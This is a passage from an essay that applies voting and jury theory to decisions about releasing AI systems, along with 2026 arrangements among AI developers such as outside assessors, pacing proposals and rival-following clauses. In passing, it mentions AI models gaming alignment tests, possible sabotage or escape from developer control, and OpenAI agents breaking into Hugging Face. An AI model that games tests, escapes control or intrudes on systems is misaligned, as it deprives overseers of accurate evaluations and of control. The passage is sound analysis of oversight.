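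Each of the five judges approves a good step 84% of the time and a bad one 16% of the time, so an approval multiplies the odds that the step is good by 5.3 and a refusal divides them by the same number. If good and bad steps are equally common, the odds that the step is good are 5.3 to 1 after a vote of three to two in favor, about 149 to 1 after four to one, and about 4,200 to 1 after a unanimous vote. The group should go ahead if these odds exceed the ratio of the harm from a bad step to the benefit from a good one. If a bad step does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, the group needs at least four approvals. If it does 200 times as much, the group needs all five, and if it does 5,000 times as much, even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

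Sah and Stiglitz also found that the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the group grows or its members become better judges, if the two kinds of mistake are equally likely. With tenfold harm, five judges need four approvals (80%), while 15 judges need nine (60%). If the typical error falls from 1 to 0.5, three approvals out of five are enough.

### Why a veto for everyone is no cure

It may seem safest to give every developer a veto over a dangerous step. But in the spoiler case, where any one actor can block a good step, the most pessimistic estimate decides. For N actors with independent errors, the chance that at least one of them blocks a step worth V is

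1 − F(V)^N,

where F(V) is the chance that a single actor approves it when errors are symmetrical. This is the formula for the unilateralist's curse with the sign of V reversed. Ten actors with vetoes would block a step worth +1 about 82% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the spoiler case with the Norse god Baldr, whom the ruler of the underworld would release only if everything wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed in the underworld. A modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Many vetoes reflect national interests, but some may reflect a different estimate of the common good. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

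Vetoes are more attractive if a step can't be undone, because a group can later reconsider a refusal but not an approval. Suppose the five judges vote once a year, with fresh errors each time, until they approve the step.

| Approvals required | Step worth −1 taken within ten votes | Average delay to a step worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One | over 99.9% | almost none |
| Three | 27% | 12 days |
| Four | 2.7% | under 3 months |
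| Five | 0.1% | 16 months |

A majority vote that looks safe when held once becomes much less safe when the group repeats it, because a bad step needs to pass only once. Requiring four approvals removes most of that danger and delays a good step by less than three months on average. Requiring unanimity adds another year of delay, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm waiting does. If the judges make the same errors every year, repeating the vote adds no danger, but a good step they wrongly block stays blocked indefinitely.

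Vetoes can also protect less when judges reason about one another. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that requiring juries to be unanimous can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person can rise with the size of the jury. This happens because the reasoning about the decisive case described earlier leads rational judges to withhold some vetoes despite an unfavourable signal.

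Reversing the roles of good and bad in the earlier example, where scientists' private signals are right 75% of the time, shows the size of the effect. Five judges who always vetoed on an unfavourable signal would let a bad step through 0.1% of the time. If they reasoned strategically, they would let it through about 14% of the time, and 15 strategic judges would do so about 18% of the time. According to *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, which calls this result the Jury Paradox, the risk never falls to zero under unanimity, however large the jury. Under majority rule, one of five judges has the deciding vote only when the other four are split evenly. Their votes then cancel out, so the judge can follow its own signal, at least if both mistakes are equally likely and equally harmful.

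### The jury theorem and shared errors

The case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a group choosing between two answers. If the members' errors are independent and each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance approaches 100%. When each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 68% of the time, in a group of 15 about 79%, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

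Independent errors are hard to obtain. Secret ballots stop voters from influencing one another, but voters still rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is probably true of all courtroom cases and of many expert panels. Adding members can then improve how the group interprets the evidence, but it can't make up for misleading evidence.

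If half the variance of each judge's error is shared, a majority of five judges will approve a step worth −1 about 11% of the time, compared with 3% if their errors are independent. Adding more judges, however many, would lower this only to about 8%, because in the remaining cases the shared error alone is large enough to mislead most of them. Shared error also makes unanimous approval weaker evidence.

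Judges can also be right about most systems and still pass most of the dangerous ones. Suppose 95% of systems are ready, and each judge recognises a ready system 98% of the time but a dangerous one only 30% of the time. Each judge is then right about 95% of the time. Yet a single judge passes a dangerous system 70% of the time, and a majority of five passes it 84% of the time, even if they err independently on each type of system. A very large group would nearly always pass it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters are plausibly competent on average over many kinds of case, but once the cases are separated finely enough to make errors independent, there will usually be some in which most voters are wrong.

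For a step that can't be undone, this is a stronger argument for vetoes than the fear of ordinary error. In the example, requiring all five judges to approve would cut the chance of passing a dangerous system to 17%, but would block a ready one about 10% of the time. By Sah and Stiglitz's rule, unanimity gives the best average result if the harm from releasing a dangerous system is between about 5 and 100 times the benefit of releasing a ready one. If the harm is greater than that, the group shouldn't release anything based on these judges' opinions and would need a better test.

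Discussion before a vote makes opinions more alike, but it also lets people share evidence that only some of them had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that sharing evidence usually improves individual judgments, although groups can also follow a poor leader or spread misleading evidence. Judges could keep some of the benefits of both independent opinions and shared evidence by writing down their estimates before the discussion and voting after it.

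### Who should vote

Limiting the vote to those able to take the step is practical because they are often easy to identify. But it can skew the result, since an organisation that thinks a technology is harmful may never build it. Suppose a step is worth −1, and the half of all organisations with the lowest estimates of its value have chosen not to develop the ability to take it. A majority of five organisations from the remaining half would approve the step about 19% of the time, compared with 3% for five drawn at random from all organisations. A vote among leading AI developers would similarly leave out people who thought the work was too dangerous to join.

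There is also a moral reason to include more people. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors voting on a step that will affect millions of others, almost all of whom oppose it. Two of the three favour the step, but that majority seems a poor justification for going ahead. If the step can't be undone, the people it affects can't correct the decision later, so they have a stronger claim to be heard beforehand.

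A wider vote may be less accurate, though. If three judges are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right about 97% of the time. If two more judges who are each right 60% of the time join with equal votes, that falls to about 94%. But nobody has a reliable list of the best judges of AI readiness, and experts chosen for a panel may share the errors of their profession. The philosopher David Estlund argues that people excluded from a decision can reasonably object unless their incompetence is beyond reasonable doubt.

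Some outsiders can't cast an informed vote, because telling them about a dangerous discovery would release it. In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that insiders could instead imagine how outsiders would vote if they understood the discovery. This is better than ignoring outsiders, but it leaves the insiders to judge what everyone else would want.

There is a case for excluding an actor from the vote if it intends to go ahead whatever the result, because voting would give it influence over the others without requiring it to give up its freedom to act alone, as they do. But exclusion doesn't stop it from acting. If one of the five judges ignores the vote and the other four require three approvals among themselves, the chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 is about 17%, nearly all of it due to the judge that ignores the vote.

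### Dissenters who were right

Bostrom and colleagues accept that history poses a problem for their principle, because much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied the judgment of their contemporaries. The 2013 version of their paper discusses Galileo. On a plain reading of the principle, he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth moves around the Sun, an implication they called embarrassing. The 2016 version leaves out Galileo but keeps the objection.

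Critics also cite people such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. They argue that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the risk of losing jobs or funding, and that a general rule of deference would slow progress further. Where a technology calls for special caution, they prefer arguments about its specific dangers.

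One reply is that people remember successful dissenters better than failed ones, particularly if the successes were rare but spectacular. Another is that the unilateralist's curse may have offset an opposite bias. If past scholars were far too deferential, a tendency to act unilaterally would have brought them closer to the right balance, and removing only that tendency would make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to replacing one worn moccasin with a new boot and keeping the other moccasin.

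The 2013 version also considers whether the pursuit of new knowledge turned out well through luck, as when a gambler wins an unwise bet. A long run of wins would normally be strong evidence against luck, but the many decisions to pursue new knowledge may have been so closely connected that they amounted to one large bet on science. Winning that bet doesn't prove that the odds were good.

If past unilateralists were lucky, people should adopt the principle of conformity, but if the curse offset excessive conformity, the principle is useful only where pressure to conform has weakened. Bostrom and colleagues think it has weakened in science, which now rewards originality and being first. The same seems true of decisions to release AI systems, since competition already pushes companies to act. An employee who argues for delay faces pressure not to speak up, so the case for deferring to the group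 is much stronger when someone wants to release a system than when someone wants to criticise the release.

The historical objection is also much weaker when a step is irreversible. Other astronomers could check Galileo's published claims and reject them if they were wrong. If a developer releases a dangerous model for anyone to download, others have no such chance to correct the mistake. Even a good record of unilateral action would be weak support for that kind of step if the record consists mainly of mistakes that people survived and corrected. The principle also wouldn't have required Galileo to change his mind. But a ban on publishing would have deprived other people of his arguments, and groups need to hear dissent if their members' errors are to stay independent.

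### Whistleblowers and powerful groups

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to them presumably thought a leak would do harm, so if Ellsberg had deferred to an imaginary vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have favoured publication.

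That reply is too convenient if people add outsiders to the group only when they dislike the result. A better reason to include outsiders is that the officials' aims may have differed from the public's. For example, officials may have wanted to protect their own reputations. The principle assumes that the group shares a goal, so it gives little reason to defer to people whose conduct the documents would expose.

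A leak is irreversible too, so whether someone should defer can't depend only on irreversibility. It also depends on what others can do afterwards. If an employee leaks a report about a safety failure, outsiders get a chance to correct the failure, though the report may contain information that helps attackers. Leaking the files needed to run a dangerous model, however, takes away the chance to keep it under control. The second leak calls for far more deference than the first, even if both employees have the same motive.

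The principle could also strengthen groups that are already too powerful. The 2013 version describes a hypothetical cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could destroy by withdrawing. If they convinced themselves that the cartel served the common good and deferred to one another, it would last longer and everyone else would be worse off. Similarly, AI companies that deferred only to one another might prevent a reckless release, but they might also agree to take an irreversible step that suited all of them. Deference within such a group protects outsiders only if the group shares their aims or gives them a say.

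*When Consensus Acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. When someone may control the judges, unanimity can be a sign of that control, while a dissenting vote suggests that the judges are still free to disagree.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone controls all five judges and makes them approve whatever is proposed, and that otherwise their errors are independent. Unanimous approval then favours the step being good (worth +1) over its being bad (worth −1) by only 9 to 1, while a vote of four to one for approval favours it by 149 to 1. When a step can't be undone, a group of developers with the same commercial interest should therefore trust its own unanimity less and find out whether anyone who objected would have been free to say so.

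## Coordination among AI developers

AI developers have no body where they vote on one another's releases. During 2026, several of them let outside assessors review their safety judgments, and many of their employees asked for a way for the companies to slow down together. Such arrangements can improve the companies' estimates, make their decisions less independent, or reduce the number of companies that can take a dangerous step alone. Most of those in place by December affected only the estimates.

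### An outside view of Anthropic's risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that nobody intended. It claims that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that harm from their known misalignment is likely to be low, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The last claim rests partly on a prior drawn from experience with earlier models. The report also includes a review by Claude, whose errors are probably not independent of those of the models being assessed.

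Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

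Agreement that the risk is low because the models are limited lasts only as long as they stay limited. It is also weak evidence that the assessment method is reliable. If an assessment would conclude "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, that conclusion raises the odds that the risk is low by a factor of less than 1.2.

The review was also less independent than an ideal second opinion. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so anything the company had overlooked could mislead them too. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

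METR had reached a similar verdict in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report. It judged that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. When METR (2026) assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March, its agreement rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. Such evidence is valuable because its errors differ from those of laboratory tests, but it becomes available only after someone has released the model.

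### How a second judge changes a close call

The clearest disagreement so far is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. In August the company told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2. In that version, Anthropic judged the estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but the one Anthropic published sounds more reassuring.

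METR then made its own estimate, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. The main measurement gave 1.9, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A company free to pick among those analyses after seeing the results could have reported almost no acceleration. METR published the whole range, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on the choice of analysis.

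In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. Two judges who share most of their evidence can still differ on a close call, and here the company was more optimistic.

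### Publication rights

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the material and report their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto what the METR employees publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

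OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If OpenAI releases a model during a delay, other developers could learn of a problem too late to account for it.

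METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. The company's stated reason was to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, because details that would help a rival correct its estimates might also help it build a stronger model sooner. But other companies receive METR's conclusion without the redacted evidence, so they can't easily combine that evidence with their own.

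Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to game them. The words "verifying" and "auditing" therefore imply more certainty than current methods can provide. An outside assessor who relies on the same immature methods as the company will share its errors. Publishing the evidence would at least allow people with other methods to look for those errors.

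### Choosing the assessor

A developer can choose its assessor under all of these arrangements. Anthropic selected METR and gave it the widest access, and OpenAI selected its four assessors. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

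Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this isn't enough. METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and has shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task, and objects that it has no authority Anthropic couldn't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

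The optimizer's curse returns when a company can choose its assessor, most obviously if it hears several and relies on the most favourable. Companies usually choose before seeing the result, but they may know which assessors tend to be lenient. Suppose half the variance in assessors' errors comes from consistent leniency or strictness that the company can observe. The most lenient of five assessors would then approve a step worth −1 about 41% of the time, compared with 16% for an assessor drawn at random.

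The following figures show how much it matters what powers the assessor has and who chooses it. Five developers are considering the same step. Every judge, inside or outside the companies, has an error of 1 and approves the step if its estimate is positive.

| Arrangement | Bad step (−1) taken, independent errors | Bad step taken, half of the error variance shared by all judges | Good step (+1) missed, independent errors |
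|---|---|---|---|
| No assessors | 58% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Each developer averages its estimate with that of its own assessor | 34% | 30% | under 0.01% |
| Each developer needs its own assessor's approval | 12% | 18% | 0.2% |
| All developers need the same assessor's approval | 9% | 13% | 16% |
| Each developer needs approval from any one of five assessors | 33% | 29% | 0.02% |

Current arrangements are closest to the second row, but only if a company gives its assessor's opinion as much weight as its own. Assessors publish their views but can't stop a release. Giving them that power would help much more, though most of the benefit would be lost if companies could shop around among five assessors.

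Using a single assessor for all five companies gives the strongest protection, but it blocks one good step in six, and when the assessor makes a mistake, all five lose their protection at once. A similar arrangement is already taking shape. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and now has staff or agreements at two of them. METR can compare companies in a way none of them can alone, and notice if one judges the same evidence far more favourably than the rest, but the whole industry then shares METR's blind spots.

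METR's record is some evidence that Anthropic didn't just look for a lenient assessor, since few companies would choose one for leniency and then let it call their work far from adequate. But so far METR has agreed with Anthropic on the main question each time. The harder test will come when an assessor thinks a model isn't ready and the company disagrees. If a regulator assigned assessors, or picked them at random from a qualified list, companies couldn't choose them for their leanings, and assessors wouldn't depend on the companies they judge for further work.

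### Asking for a way to slow down

Better estimates of readiness don't help with a rival that ignores them. On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask the government to slow development yet.

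The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei and staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) later counted 1,324, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also endorsed the aim as a company, saying that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

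The letter did not restrict any company's actions, but it changed what the companies know about one another. A developer's case for going first depends heavily on how sure it is that its rivals will not wait, and the letter made that assumption harder to defend. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes each lab as possibly preferring a general slowdown but fearing being the only one to slow down. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman said it might be necessary to pace development to give society time to adapt.

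Some AI developers have shown restraint without any agreement. Cotra notes that by late September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Each company could reverse its decision by itself, and a slowdown at two companies does not correct a third company's optimism.

### Amodei's plan

In September Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside the companies, joint control by democratic governments and industry over the pace of AI, and American efforts to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model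 to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Like voluntary testing, mandatory testing would improve estimates, but it would also cover companies that prefer not to test. Giving the government the power to block training would go further, because no company could then take the step on its own judgment alone. In the simple model, this power has the same effect as the common assessor in the table, so it would sometimes stop good steps too. The government would also need assessors of its own whose errors differed from the industry's.

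The waiting period leaves the number of actors unchanged but gives people time to discover a mistake before one model's flaws can affect its successor. If safety work halves the risk every year, as in one of Bostrom's cases, 60 days would remove about 11% of the risk and 90 days about 16%. The larger benefit may come from new evidence. If each of five developers had to repeat its assessment after the wait, with errors independent of the first, the chance that at least one took a step worth −1 would fall from 58% to 12%. If half the variance of each error came from flaws that the second assessment repeated, the chance would fall only to 28%.

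Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of this rule. On the same assumption about safety work, two weeks would remove less than 3% of the risk. That is long enough for another round of tests but not for much new research, and the rule binds only Anthropic.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the September call, but the detailed plan has had less support. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve its own interests.

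This charge is hard to test by looking at the rules' effects, because an effective rule and a self-serving one can have similar results. Costly requirements may keep new companies out, which reduces the number of actors who can make a fatal mistake but also protects the profits of existing companies. A more useful test is how much the plan would restrict Anthropic itself. The waiting period would most restrict whichever company has the strongest models, which counts against the charge.

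A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which leaked in the autumn, counts in its favour. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. Whether his new proposal escapes the objection will depend on the standard of proof it sets for blocking a training run. If the government must be certain of disaster before it intervenes, it will let through most of the steps that worry Amodei.

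### Promises, statutes and antitrust law

On September 29, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

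The accord could therefore bring outside estimates to companies that had none. But companies will choose their own auditors, and they will hire them a month before the standards arrive. Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor's adverse finding may embarrass a company but can't prevent a release.

Laws in California, New York and Illinois already require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports from developers of the most powerful models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Incident reports are particularly useful against these errors because they come from real use and may expose a mistake that every company's tests share. However, they reach other developers only after something has gone wrong, so they protect best against harms that begin small.

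Antitrust law is an obstacle to agreements between the companies. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

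AI companies can reduce the unilateralist's curse by comparing evidence without agreeing on what to do. Actors who pool their estimates are much less likely to take a bad step, even if each remains free to go ahead. This limits the conflict with antitrust law, which exists to keep competitors' decisions independent. Exchanging test results carries less legal risk than agreeing on how fast to proceed, and it provides much of the statistical benefit. Clear guidance on what companies may share would therefore help considerably, even without an antitrust exemption. Companies may still be unwilling to share, as Anthropic's redactions show.

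Legislation would largely avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same legal limit have not made a private agreement. It would also protect customers better than a deal among companies that might share an interest in higher prices.

### Developers outside the agreements

Any agreement leaves some developers out. Suppose eight companies can take a step worth −1. If all decide independently, the chance that at least one takes it is 75%. If five of them share their estimates and act on the average while three stay outside, the chance is still 41%, nearly all of it due to the three outsiders. Adding a sixth or seventh member would lower this chance more than making the agreement among the five stricter.

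Developers outside an agreement usually lag behind the leaders. The best models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest American ones. An agreement among the leaders may therefore delay a dangerous ability by months but not prevent it. The delay has very little value unless the leaders use it to study the danger and prepare defences.

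Developers can't recall open weights once they release them, so a late mistake is as permanent as an early one. In July the American industry split over open weights. Willison describes a letter in support of open models that Anthropic didn't sign. The company answered that it had never advocated a ban, but Amodei warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with stronger models than America's. Open release can also help with the two curses, because many outsiders can test a published model with methods its developer never considered. They can find errors that all the companies share, but only after the decision to release.

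A developer outside an agreement may still take precautions. According to The Next Web, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, and this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot evidently saw the danger and gave up some performance to reduce it, then judged the remaining ability acceptable and published the weights in November. Other companies could not have prevented this, even if they had judged the risk to be higher.

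American companies can be outsiders too. Amazon, which released a downloadable model called Ergo on December 1, isn't among the six companies that accepted the White House's deadlines. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline leaves each country free to act, but it could reveal errors that neither would otherwise learn about.

### Clauses that follow a rival

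Some companies' safety frameworks allow one developer's mistake to spread. OpenAI added the most explicit clause of this kind to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whether the company adopted its protective measures depended partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

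Anthropic's current policy has a similar result in a different way, because the company can justify proceeding by arguing that its systems add little to the risk from other developers' systems. In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces, Calvin says the third version of the policy abandoned Anthropic's earlier promise to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

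There is a sensible argument for such clauses. If a rival has already given the public a dangerous ability, a careful company that withholds the same ability may protect nobody and lose influence. The argument is strongest when the first release does nearly all the harm, as with a published recipe for a weapon. It is much weaker when each new system adds its own risk, as with AI agents that might escape their developers' control.

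Suppose five companies each set their safeguards by their own estimate of what is needed, and their levels are right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The company with the loosest safeguards will, on average, be about 1.16 below the right level. If the others may then relax until they are only slightly stricter than that company, the whole group can end up almost 1.16 too low. Requiring them to stay stricter than the loosest company slows this decline but doesn't stop it, because they are still compared with the company that most underestimated what was needed. With three more developers outside the agreement, the loosest of the eight will be about 1.42 below the right level on average.

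Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to release a system worth −1, and once one releases, the others lower their threshold for release from zero to −1. The chance that at least one releases is still 58%, but when that happens, an average of 2.8 developers release instead of 1.4. If each system adds its own risk, lowering the threshold doubles the harm.

The clause also treats a rival's release only as a change in circumstances, although it is evidence too. If one of five developers goes ahead on its own estimate while the other four hold back, their decisions amount to a four-to-one vote against the step. A company that then relaxes its safeguards does so when the other companies' decisions most strongly suggest that the first one was wrong. Shared errors and private motives would weaken this inference, but they wouldn't make the lone release a reason for confidence.

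Companies could instead write these clauses to take effect only after three of the five had released. That would amount to a majority in favour only if each of the three had relied on its own estimate, so a company that released because a rival had done so would have to be left out of the count.
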